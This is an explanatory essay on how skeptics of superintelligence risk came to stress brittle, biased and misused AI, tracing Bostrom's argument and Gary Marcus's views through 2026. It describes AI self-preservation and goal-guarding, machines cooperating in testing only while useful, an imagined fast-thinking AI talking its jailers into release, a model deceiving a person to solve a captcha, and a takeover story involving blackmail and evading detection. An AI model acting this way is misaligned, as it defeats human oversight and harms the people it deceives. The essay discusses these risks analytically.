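# How skeptics of superintelligence risk came to take other AI dangers seriously

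## The superintelligence argument and the people who rejected it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do work that people do by thinking, such as recognising faces or translating text. Some researchers and philosophers fear that it will one day produce a superintelligence, a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and that this machine could destroy humanity. Many others, including some who built the field, think this fear is misplaced. In this dispute, a "skeptic" is someone who doubts that superintelligent AI is a likely cause of human extinction. A skeptic may still think AI is dangerous, and many of the best-known skeptics have warned for years about AI that is unreliable, discriminatory, or used by people who mean harm.

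The dispute became public after 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, but both positions are older. Bostrom drew on ideas that go back to 1965, and AI researchers who rejected those ideas were already calling for work on other dangers in 2009.

### The argument in seven steps

Readers have condensed Bostrom's case in different ways. The legal scholar John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), found three theses at the heart of it. An argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, has a separate premise about the machine's power over physical resources. With the steps that lead up to these claims, the whole argument goes like this:

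1. People can build a machine that surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.
2. Designing AI is one of those tasks, so the machine could improve itself or design a better successor, which could do the same again. The climb might be fast.
3. The first machine to make the climb could gain a lead that no government or rival machine could close.
4. Intelligence does not bring good intentions with it. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis.
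5. Very different final goals give an agent the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. This is instrumental convergence.
6. Giving a machine a goal that stays safe when something far cleverer than its makers pursues it is hard, and after the third step nobody may be able to correct a mistake.
7. Unless people solve that problem beforehand, an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future) is a plausible default outcome.

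"Default" here means what happens if nobody takes special care. Bostrom did not think doom was certain, and he believed a superintelligence with the right goal could end disease and poverty.

### From Good to Bostrom

The idea of a machine that designs its own successors comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not pursue what would happen if it was not docile. He was mostly hopeful, and claimed in his opening sentence that human survival depends on building the machine early. To estimate its value, he started from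 an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth 100,000 million pounds to the world, suggested a million times that figure, and remarked that "the sign is uncertain". He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000, and the missed date gave later skeptics a fair reason to doubt forecasts in this field.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge warned about superintelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He used "Singularity" for the point at which machines of greater than human intelligence drive progress so fast that people can no longer follow or predict it, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His more lasting contribution was to argue that people could not simply lock such a machine up. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers, he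 wrote, would need only a few years of his own time to come up with helpful advice for them that happened to set him free. Vinge argued that strict built-in rules would also fail, because they would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. The same competition would defeat a ban. He listed human extinction among the possible results, but he also described how he could be wrong. If single neurons do far more computing than most experts supposed, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and progress might level off before anything "woke up".

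Neither writer explained why a superintelligence would do anything terrible. Bostrom tried to in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from 2003, where he imagined a well-meaning team that mistakenly gives a superintelligence the top goal of manufacturing paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. This thought experiment, the paperclip maximizer, came to stand for the whole argument. People often misread it as a story about a hateful or foolish machine, though the machine is neither. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says, "The issue is not malice, but indifference."

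Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the two supporting theses their standard form. By "intelligence" he meant only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which a machine could use to count grains of sand. He argued that a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily work out what is right and do it. Even if moral facts exist and move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, but leaves open how likely each one is. On likelihood, Bostrom relied on the further claim that a machine that cares only about the decimals of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. He gave much less argument for this claim than for the thesis itself.

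Instrumental convergence does more to turn the possibility into a danger. Bostrom named five subgoals that would serve almost any final goal:

- survival, since a machine that no longer runs can seldom advance its goal;
- keeping the present goal unchanged, since a future self with another goal would stop pursuing this one;
- greater intelligence;
- better technology;
- more resources.

Even a modest goal might not make a machine safe. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. People could be both a threat to its plans and matter it could use. Good behaviour during testing would prove little, because a machine might cooperate only as long as cooperation served its goal. Bostrom added that a machine facing rivals of similar strength might gain nothing by grabbing resources, though he admitted that nobody fully understood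 such cases. His popularisers tend to omit this qualification.

*Superintelligence* put these pieces together and added an account of speed. As Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, summarises it, Bostrom treated the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of growth = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. At first people supply the effort. Past a "crossover point" the system supplies most of it, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. If difficulty rises faster than effort, growth slows. Much of the technical disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about recalcitrance.

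### Why distance in time is no answer

The most common objection in 2014 and 2015 was that nobody was close to building a superintelligent machine. Bostrom largely agreed. In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, he observed that experts had placed human-level AI about twenty years ahead ever since the 1940s, and he avoided the word "singularity" because of its utopian associations. His argument requires that superintelligence be possible and that making it safe might take longer than the warning people get, but it doesn't depend on a particular date. Bostrom thought the stakes were high enough to justify serious study even at "a moderately small probability".

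In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander pointed out that Bostrom expected human-level AI significantly later than the average researcher in a survey Bostrom had helped to run. Alexander concluded that the two camps differed mainly over when to start preparing. He overstated their agreement, since some skeptics thought the scenario incoherent and would not have considered any preparation sensible. But he was right that "it is a long way off" does not answer the argument unless the objector also gives a reason to think that people will see the danger coming and still have time to deal with it.

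### A skeptical panel with worries of its own

The clearest early case of researchers who doubted the superintelligence argument but worried about other AI dangers is a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up in 2008. AAAI asked the panel to consider the "myths and potential realities" behind public anxiety about AI's long-term future. The members, all established AI researchers, talked for months by email and phone, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had debated the risks of gene splicing in 1975.

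Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The panel's group on these subjects wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the panel, contrasted their situation with that of biologists who had met during a moratorium on fast-moving research, whereas AI scientists considered progress in their own field somewhat disappointing.

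Yet the same panelists asked for research on ways to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to "minimize unexpected outcomes". They wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and hand control back to people smoothly. They asked who would be liable when an autonomous system made a damaging and unforeseen decision, in medicine or in the targeting of weapons, and how machines that feign emotion would affect the people who deal with them. They also expected criminals and hostile governments to use AI. Software might study a person or an organisation over a long period and then secretly act against them. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack, but the panel still recommended defensive research "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

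So these skeptics were willing to support research on harms that had not yet happened. They backed work on one speculative danger while calling another improbable, apparently because they could describe how the first would come about with tools much like the ones they had. Their concern about other dangers arose alongside their doubt about superintelligence, not after it.

The panel was also divided. David McAllester, who according to Slate Star Codex chaired its discussion of long-term control, thought the Singularity was certain to happen eventually and could happen within a couple of decades. Eric Horvitz, the co-chair, compared the idea that an automated receptionist could lead to a machine takeover to the idea that a kite could evolve into a 747. But he also told an interviewer that the stakes made it worth "investing time and effort to be proactive" even if the chance was small. Yann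 LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and probably the loudest skeptic of 2015, also wanted precautions and ethics panels, but said there was plenty of time.

### Four kinds of doubt

People who reject the superintelligence argument attack it in different places, and what would change their minds differs accordingly.

Some skeptics think superintelligence is impossible, very distant or too poorly defined to reason about. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, held a version of this view in 2015. In remarks that Brundage quotes, Bengio suggested that AI might hit "a kind of wall" because problems grow exponentially more complex, and that the same wall might explain why whales, with their bigger brains, are not superintelligent. In terms of Bostrom's fraction, he was suggesting that recalcitrance rises steeply. The economist Robin Hanson accepted that machines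 would become very capable but doubted that one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. He argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is "no one place to improve it". Oren Etzioni later surveyed AAAI's fellows to show how remote they thought superintelligence was. As late as March 2025, an AAAI report recorded skepticism about current approaches to general, human-level AI, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*. Of the four doubts, the one about capability is the most open to testing, because each new system provides evidence about it.

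A second group accepts that very capable machines may come but doubts that they would want to dominate. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the best-known member of this group, argues that intelligence is the ability to reach goals, and that a wish to dominate is a separate trait that evolution gave to some animals and that engineers need not copy. Bostrom replies that a machine would seek power as a means to its goals, even if it did not want power for its own sake, and much of the later argument is about whether that follows.

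Other skeptics doubted the evidence. Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin argued in Communications of the ACM in 2017 that much or all of the case "seems to rest on mere logical possibility". Many disasters are logically possible, they wrote, and a sensible response requires both an estimate of the risk and an understanding of the mechanism behind it. Climate science and gene editing offer both, but in their view AI did not. This objection fits the orthogonality thesis well, because Bostrom himself presented that thesis as a claim about possibility. It fits instrumental convergence less well, because that is a claim about how capable agents would tend to behave, which can be tested once such agents exist. Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist, compares the skeptics to climate change deniers in his survey *AI Risk Skepticism*, but concedes that nobody can run safety tests on a superintelligence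 that does not exist, so the evidence about it is weaker than the evidence about present systems. Fisher and Severini (2025) recall in *Making AI Inevitable* that Geoffrey Hinton, an eminent scientist who has warned of extinction, attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and described himself as "mildly depressed".

The last doubt is about who gains if people believe the story. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, wrote in 2023 that some who warn of danger are company heads who would profit from regulation that keeps out new competitors. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, critics whose politics are very different from his, trace enthusiasm for transformative AI to an ideology they consider friendly to authoritarian rule and eugenics. Yampolskiy directs the suspicion at those who dismiss the danger, since AI researchers and their employers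 have careers and share options that depend on the belief that their product is safe. Andreessen, who invests in AI, is open to the same charge. Knowing people's motives may help a reader decide whose claims to check, but it cannot show whether any of the seven steps is false.

Many people combine these doubts. In one article, Dubhashi and Lappin added to their complaint about evidence that recent successes came from narrow systems trained on human-labelled examples. That second objection is now outdated, because language models learn mostly from unlabelled text and handle many kinds of task, but these models don't resolve the complaint about evidence.

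### What the skeptics feared instead

Dubhashi and Lappin called mass unemployment the "very real and substantive threat" from AI. Other skeptics more often named brittleness, algorithmic bias and misuse. A brittle system performs well on familiar inputs but fails on slightly different ones. For example, a vision program that reads clean road signs correctly may misread one with a few stickers on it. Algorithmic bias means systematic errors or outcomes that harm some groups more than others, as when a hiring program learns from a firm's past choices and marks down women because the firm used to hire mostly men. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as a fraudster cloning a relative's voice to ask for money.

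The computer scientist Pedro Domingos summarized this outlook in his book *The Master Algorithm* (2015). People worry that computers will get too smart and take over the world, he wrote, but the real problem is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". By then, programs with no understanding of a person's circumstances were helping to decide who got a loan or a job interview. Domingos thought the danger came from giving wide powers to incompetent machines, so better machines would reduce it, whereas Bostrom thought the danger started with better machines. Both can be right about different machines at different times, but a skeptic who quotes Domingos against Bostrom still has to explain what happens when computers become more competent.

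## Unreliable machines with too much access

Domingos's line about stupid computers that have already taken over sums up an argument that several AI researchers developed between 2015 and 2022. Even a machine that is not clever can do great harm if it fails in ways its users do not expect and they have let it act on money, weapons, medical care or other people.

### How a trained system goes wrong

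Most modern AI comes from machine learning. Engineers gather examples, a program adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until its answers fit them, and the engineers test the result on other examples from the same collection. A good test score is evidence that the program will handle similar cases, but only weak evidence about different ones, because nobody chose which features of the examples the program would rely on.

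If nearly every photograph of a cow in a collection also shows grass, a program can label most of the cows correctly by detecting grass. Testing it on photographs from the same collection will not reveal the problem, because those cows stand on grass too, but the program will fail when shown a cow on a beach. Robert Geirhos and colleagues described this pattern across many fields in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). John Zech and colleagues had found a medical case in 2018, when they trained neural networks (programs built from layers of simple adjustable units) to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. About a third of the images from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with roughly one in a hundred elsewhere, and the networks could identify where an image came from almost perfectly. The hospital therefore helped predict the diagnosis, but only for hospitals in the training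 set.

Other failures need an attacker. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered very slightly to make a system fail. The simplest kind of image classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who knows the weights can nudge every pixel by a tiny amount, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, so that all the nudges push the score the same way:

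change in score = size of nudge × average size of weight × number of pixel values

An attacker can fool an image classifier by changing each pixel slightly in the direction that favors a chosen label. In a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results, these small changes add up. If an image has 150,000 pixel values, the weights average 0.01 in size, and each value changes by 0.007 on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1, the score moves by 10.5. In a standard classifier, that multiplies the odds of the attacker's chosen label by about 36,000. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the score by about 0.03. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that large neural networks behave enough like this simple sum for the same attack to work on them. After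 changes too small for the eye to see, their network classified a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Ordinary testing misses the weakness because chance almost never produces the right pattern of changes, though an attacker can calculate it.

Rare situations cause trouble even without an attacker. Suppose a self-driving car could meet 10,000 kinds of odd situation, each of which turns up once in ten million miles. The car will meet one about every thousand miles. A test fleet that drives a million miles will encounter roughly a thousand odd situations, but about nine in ten of the kinds will never appear. If the engineers fix every fault they saw, the car will still meet an unfamiliar kind about every 1,100 miles. The psychologist and AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus, in an undated column for Communications of the ACM, called such edge cases "a serious, unsolved problem, $100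 billion later". How much this matters depends on whether a system can work out a sensible response to something new, which Marcus and others thought these systems could not do.

### The patients with asthma

The case that researchers cite most often dates from the mid-1990s and involved no attacker or rare event. A group in the United States trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. A neural network did best. Given one patient who had died and one who had survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who had died about 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a standard statistical method. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

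In the hospital records, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma died less often than other patients, even though doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, and the care worked. A hospital that followed a model's prediction that these patients were at low risk would have sent them home without the treatment that made the prediction true.

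The group decided not to use the neural network on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but because the network was unreadable, they couldn't know what similar patterns it contained. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, told the story with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), where they trained a new kind of model on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients. It was about as accurate as the network, but doctors could see how much each factor raised or lowered a patient's predicted risk, and could edit the model. It too rated patients with asthma as lower risk, and did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain.

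More testing on past records would not have caught the fault, because the prediction was correct for those records. The network was harmless as a research exercise, but it would have endangered patients once a hospital let it decide who went home.

### From faults to a threat model

Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired its skeptical panel of 2009, made the general argument in the year of Caruana's paper. In *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015) they wrote that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of how hard problems limit what any program can learn or work out. They still wanted computer scientists to study loss of control "via any pathway", however small and distant the risk. But they asked for much more work on five nearer risks:

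- **Bugs.** Programmers make mistakes, and it is hard to guarantee the behaviour of a system that learned from data, especially in situations nobody foresaw.
- **Cyberattacks.** An enemy can change a system's behaviour by tampering with its training data or with the preferences built into it.
- **The Sorcerer's Apprentice.** A passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 miles an hour.
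- **Shared autonomy.** A pilot who takes over suddenly from an autopilot may not understand what the aircraft is doing. Such misunderstandings have contributed to crashes.
- **Social and economic effects.** Automation may already be widening the gap between economic output per person and typical wages.

They also described a machine with access to dangerous resources, such as large weapons systems, major parts of the financial markets, or devices that make biologically active molecules. "Such a system would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks," they wrote. In a video published with the article, Dietterich gave a more ordinary example, a system that recommends treatments and must handle a patient with a new disease.

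Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, went further in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), claiming that all the threats on Dietterich and Horvitz's list came from AI that is "too dumb, not too smart". His claim fits bugs well, but not their fifth class, which they attribute to "increasingly competent automation". It also fits the airport example poorly. Dietterich and Horvitz pointed out that many stories about runaway superintelligence are variations on that example, and a faster car with the same instruction would be more dangerous.

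Bundy is more convincing on how people come to trust dumb machines. A person who excels at Go is usually clever in other ways, so people assume the same of a program that does, and they use it for tasks it can't do. He wanted every system to carry a model of its own limits and to warn users who asked it to go beyond them. He thought mistakes of this kind would normally hurt only individuals, but that a dumb machine could threaten humanity if somebody connected it to weapons of mass destruction. In 1983 the Reagan administration proposed a missile shield in which satellites would detect a Soviet launch and lasers would destroy the missiles before they reached orbit. The system would have had only seconds to act, too little time for a person to check the alarm. Early-warning systems had already mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, and each time people had stopped any retaliation.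 Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the shield would probably start the war it was meant to prevent.

His evidence that AI would stay narrow has held up less well. He relied on four systems, including a chess program and a self-driving car, neither of which could do the other's task. In 2017, a reader's letter in Communications of the ACM already called this evidence too limited, given progress in vision and speech. A single language model now writes software, translates and answers medical questions.

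The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) gave a similar explanation of misplaced trust in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, an essay on his website that distinguished performance from competence. If a person tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee, we assume they also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. An image-labelling program at the time could produce the caption but had none of this related knowledge. Brooks called machine learning "very brittle" because engineers had to prepare each new problem by hand.

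Brooks was arguing mainly against bad forecasts, and had less to say about danger. He wrote that people who describe a future machine as having unlimited power are treating it as magic, and that their claims can't be refuted. He also argued that growth that looks exponential may stop, and that hostile superintelligence would not arrive as a surprise, because merely belligerent machines would come first, and "really grumpy machines" before those. He called the paperclip story "a nutty fantasy", partly because a machine able to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Bostrom's answer is that the machine might understand perfectly and not care. Brooks also pointed out that factories are slow to change, and that some still ran software from 1990. That is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover of industry, but it is less reassuring about software, which, as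 he noted, costs almost nothing to deploy. Some of his evidence is also out of date, since current models answer the Frisbee questions easily and have long passed his other benchmark, a student one month into a first programming course.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also wrote about overconfidence. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she traced the field's cycles of excitement and disappointment to four mistaken assumptions. Researchers take success at a narrow task for a step towards general intelligence. They expect tasks that are easy for people to be easy for machines, although walking through a crowd has proved harder to program than chess. They describe programs with words such as "understand" or "read", and then take those words literally. And they assume that intelligence is entirely in the brain, so that a machine could have it without a body, emotions or a culture.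 In her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, she wrote that in the short term she worried most that people would give AI systems too much autonomy without knowing their limits.

Deborah Raji, a researcher who audits AI systems, studied products already on sale. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), she and her colleagues criticized lawmakers, companies and even many critics of AI for assuming that a deployed system does what its seller claims. They sorted failures by where they start. Some products attempt the impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. Others are badly designed or lack safety features, break once they meet real users and attackers, or never had the advertised abilities. Raji's group also cited research showing that many "intelligent" systems in public agencies were simple formulas with hand-written rules, and that policymakers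 tend to define AI by its likeness to people, which may lead them to neglect more mundane problems. If the trouble is that a product does not work, governments can use existing consumer protection and product liability laws without needing a theory of machine minds.

### Gary Marcus, from 2013 to 2026

Marcus took this argument to newspapers, television and, in May 2023, the US Senate. He has also written about extinction for thirteen years, so readers can check what he believed at each point.

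Marcus was initially closer to Bostrom's view than his later reputation suggests. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Marcus (2013) cited Bostrom on threats that could wipe out humanity and agreed that there were "compelling arguments" for counting future AI among them, at least in principle. He complained that the United States spent more than $2.5 billion a year studying climate change but, by his informal estimate, less than 1% of that on the risks of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI combined.

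In October of the same year he reviewed James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* for the New Yorker, in an essay that the Oxford Martin School reproduced. He thought machines would probably surpass people at almost everything before the end of the century. He called Barrat's argument, which was close to Bostrom's instrumental convergence, "glib", and observed that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had shown no interest in acquiring anything. But he warned readers against taking comfort from Deep Blue, since machines' goals might change as they grew smarter. Once machines could improve themselves, he concluded, the risk that they would outwit people in a struggle for resources "cannot simply be dismissed". In PBS's *In conversation with Gary Marcus on robots and Spike Jonze's Her*, he likewise said that the frightening stories were probably fanciful, but that nobody had proved it, so work on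 safety should start early.

The worry about access had appeared by the end of 2014. According to a summary of his Wall Street Journal essay *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat–Yet*, Marcus (2014) said that the existential danger was many decades away but that people were already giving automated systems a great deal of power, for example in stock markets and driverless cars. He suggested more research on program verification (proving that software does what its designers intend) and laws on the use of automation in risky settings.

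*Rebooting AI*, a 2019 book by Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, blamed AI's dangers on brittle systems and the gullible people who use them. Marcus and Davis argued that people credit machines with understanding they lack, mistake success on an easy version of a problem for progress on the hard one, and assume that a system that works most of the time will soon work all of the time. They wanted machines with common sense and did not expect more data alone to produce it.

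In an undated Big Think video, whose page credits him with *Rebooting AI*, Marcus rejected the paperclip story. He said a machine able to hunt people down for the metal in their bodies would have a lot of common sense, and that with common sense, some legislation and a basic rule against harming humans, "I think we'll be OK". He worried instead that "current AI is lousy" and was already helping to decide who got a job or went to jail. Alluding to the White House, he added that how much power somebody has matters more than how bright they are.

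Language models made that remark more pressing. In March 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told an interviewer that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. Marcus, who had just signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, passed the warning on, and surprised readers asked whether he had changed sides. He answered with *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. In the near term, he worried about "MAI risk", from mediocre AI that is unreliable but has vast numbers of users and ever more access to the world. The company Adept had just raised $350 million to connect language models to practically any software. "In principle, a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world", he wrote. He also quoted Europol, the European Union's police agency, on the use of language models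 for fraud and terrorism, and described how AI-made propaganda and terrorism might lead to nuclear war.

That summer he told the news agency AFP, in an interview published by CGTN as *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), that he was not very concerned about extinction, "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete. He worried more about poor control over the systems companies were already building. In his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*, he listed twelve immediate threats from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound), from disinformation and market manipulation to overreliance on unreliable systems, and demanded regulation. A hostile review, the Washington Free Beacon's *AI in the Crosshairs*, credited him with good intentions but called many of the book's assertions one-sided and unsupported.

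In July 2025, Marcus raised his "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI brings catastrophe, often extinction. In May he had called outright extinction "vanishingly unlikely", but *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* put his p(doom) at "maybe 3%". He changed his estimate because of Elon Musk's conduct. Musk's company xAI had released Grok 4 and could not stop the model's praise of Hitler and sexual violence, and Musk had said that even if AI turned out badly he would like to be alive to see it. He also hoped to build billions of robots. Marcus imagined a reckless man with worldwide influence and a "massively empowered (not necessarily very smart)" AI that he could not control. This was the earlier worry about an idiot with the nuclear codes, now applied to a specific person and his robots. Marcus added that Musk had almost no chance of building a billion robots within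 the decade.

Two months later Marcus reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. He introduced the review on his own site, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, with the words "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz's sympathetic survey of the book's reception, quotes the review at length. Marcus agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that AI might go rogue, that nobody knows how to make machines behave in ways compatible with human interests, and that superintelligence might come relatively soon. But he did not accept that a machine smarter than people must try to eliminate them, or that people could do nothing to stop it.

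He also objected that the book's story is very unlikely because it requires a series of improbable steps, in which the machine builds a biological weapon, blackmails people successfully and stays undetected throughout. If five steps each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is about 3%. Mowshowitz replies that the book describes one route among many, and that a capable machine would keep backup plans. With ten independent routes at 3% each, the chance that at least one works is about 27%. But the routes are not fully independent. If they all depend on the machine staying unnoticed for the first month, for example, one alert engineer could block all ten. The machine's overall chance of success is therefore higher than the estimate for a single route but lower than the estimate that treats the routes as independent.

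By September 2026 Marcus was writing with less patience. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, had told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) answered that viewers need not worry about that scenario. He expected superintelligence eventually, but even a superintelligent machine with a motive would need a way to kill every last person, and he had never seen anyone explain how with "nuance and sophistication". He also accused those he called doomers of having made the AI companies richer. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes another post from the same days, in which he called Coxon's account exaggerated on timing but "plausible" as a picture of dangerous thinking inside the companies.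 In October he predicted that AI would lead to deaths and said that companies could not be left to police themselves, Moriarty (2026) reported for Fox Business in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

### Had his beliefs changed?

In March 2023 Marcus wrote, "My beliefs have not in fact changed", referring mainly to his views that language models have little to do with superintelligence and that machines which rapidly improve themselves are not an immediate prospect. The statement is accurate on the timing, where nothing he had published since 2013 contradicts him, and on his worry about unreliable systems with too much power, which goes back at least to 2014. His emphasis on criminals was new in 2023. Language models had come into wide use, so his attention moved from sloppy automated decisions towards deliberate misuse.

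Marcus was less consistent about the superintelligence scenario. In the Big Think video, he called the whole idea science fiction, arguing that computers had gone from being unable to play Go to beating the best human while their desire for actual territory stayed at zero. He had made the same argument about Deep Blue in his 2013 New Yorker essay, but there he warned that a machine's present indifference proves little about smarter successors. By March 2023 he was again saying that "not inconceivable" was "exactly right", even for some of Yudkowsky's long-term scenarios. His change in 2023 was therefore partly a return to his position of ten years earlier.

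His reversal is smaller than it looks, because his optimism in the video was conditional. He expected people to be safe once machines had common sense and basic values, and he assumed no machine would become resourceful enough to be a threat before then. In 2025 he saw companies connecting models to everything without first giving them common sense or basic values.

The July 2025 shift is the only clear change of belief, since he describes it as one himself. But the figures don't establish a trend, because he called the 1% he mentioned in 2023 "just a thought experiment" and gave no calculation for the 3%. He raised his estimate because of what he had seen of a powerful man and a badly controlled product, which his older argument about power already covered. His view of what a superintelligence would want did not change. The September 2026 essay does not revise the argument about power, and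 it claims that extinction won't happen by 2030, which is much narrower than claiming it will never happen.

### Ten thousand errors a day

The argument about mediocre AI comes down to a product:

harm per day = actions per day × serious errors per action × average damage per error

A system that takes 100 million actions a day will make 10,000 serious errors a day even if its error rate sounds dependable, at one in 10,000 actions. The harm from each error depends on what the system has access to. A wrong answer in a chat window may waste a few minutes, while the same mistake in a program that can move money or order drugs may do far more damage.

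A million workers who each took 100 actions a day and erred at the same rate would also make 10,000 serious errors, so the total alone does not show that machines are worse than people. But the workers would make different errors, and colleagues would notice some of them. Copies of one model share its faults, so an input that makes one copy fail will often make them all fail, perhaps in the same hour. People also tend to stop checking a system after they have seen it succeed thousands of times.

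People who fear superintelligence usually reply that errors of this kind shrink as models improve, whereas a competent machine with the wrong goal gets better at reaching that goal. Bundy himself expected the "areas of dumbness" to grow narrower, though not to disappear. Mowshowitz makes the point about competent machines in response to Marcus's point that existing AI has shown no malice. He argues that the danger comes from indifference combined with great ability, and that earlier systems were harmless only because they lacked the ability.

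The second half of the reply is sound if such a machine ever exists, but the first half needs two corrections. A lower error rate reduces harm only if it falls faster than use grows. If a model becomes ten times more reliable and people therefore use it for a hundred times as many actions, the 10,000 daily errors become 100,000. Greater accuracy also leaves some faults in place. The neural network was the most accurate model in the pneumonia project, but the records it learned from still linked asthma to a lower risk of death. A system that accounted for why those patients survived would have avoided the mistake, but predicting the same records more accurately would not have supplied that explanation.

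Limiting access helps against both dangers, but more against mediocre programs. A mediocre program without the password to a bank's systems will probably stay out of them, but Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner might talk somebody into giving him the password. Marcus's own evidence suggests that the difference is one of degree. In March 2023 he cited a report by OpenAI that a language model, which he considered mediocre, had tricked a person into solving a captcha, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out.

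## Discrimination, labour and concentrated power

Multiplying actions, errors and damage gives an estimate of total harm that doesn't distinguish among victims. Another group of critics asked whom the errors hurt and who profits from the machines. Most of them were already studying discrimination, working conditions or corporate power when the extinction argument became famous, so their questions did not come from doubts about superintelligence. They judged the argument by what they had already seen.

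Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, put their case to a wide audience in June 2016 with *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, an essay in The New York Times. She called the "hand-wringing" over the singularity a distraction from the sexism and racism that engineers were building into software already in use. In her closing lines, quoted in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017), she grants that a machine predator may be the biggest risk for affluent white men, but "for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here". Undark replied that such arguments, "however valid", do not address Bostrom's worry. That is fair, since software can discriminate today whether or not a superintelligence arrives later. But anyone could test Crawford's claim about existing software, and reporters had tested one product a month before her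 essay appeared.

### Risk scores in a Florida county

COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, gives criminal defendants a score from 1 to 10 for how likely they are to offend again. It draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. The questions cover education and employment but not race. In Broward County, Florida, officials used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

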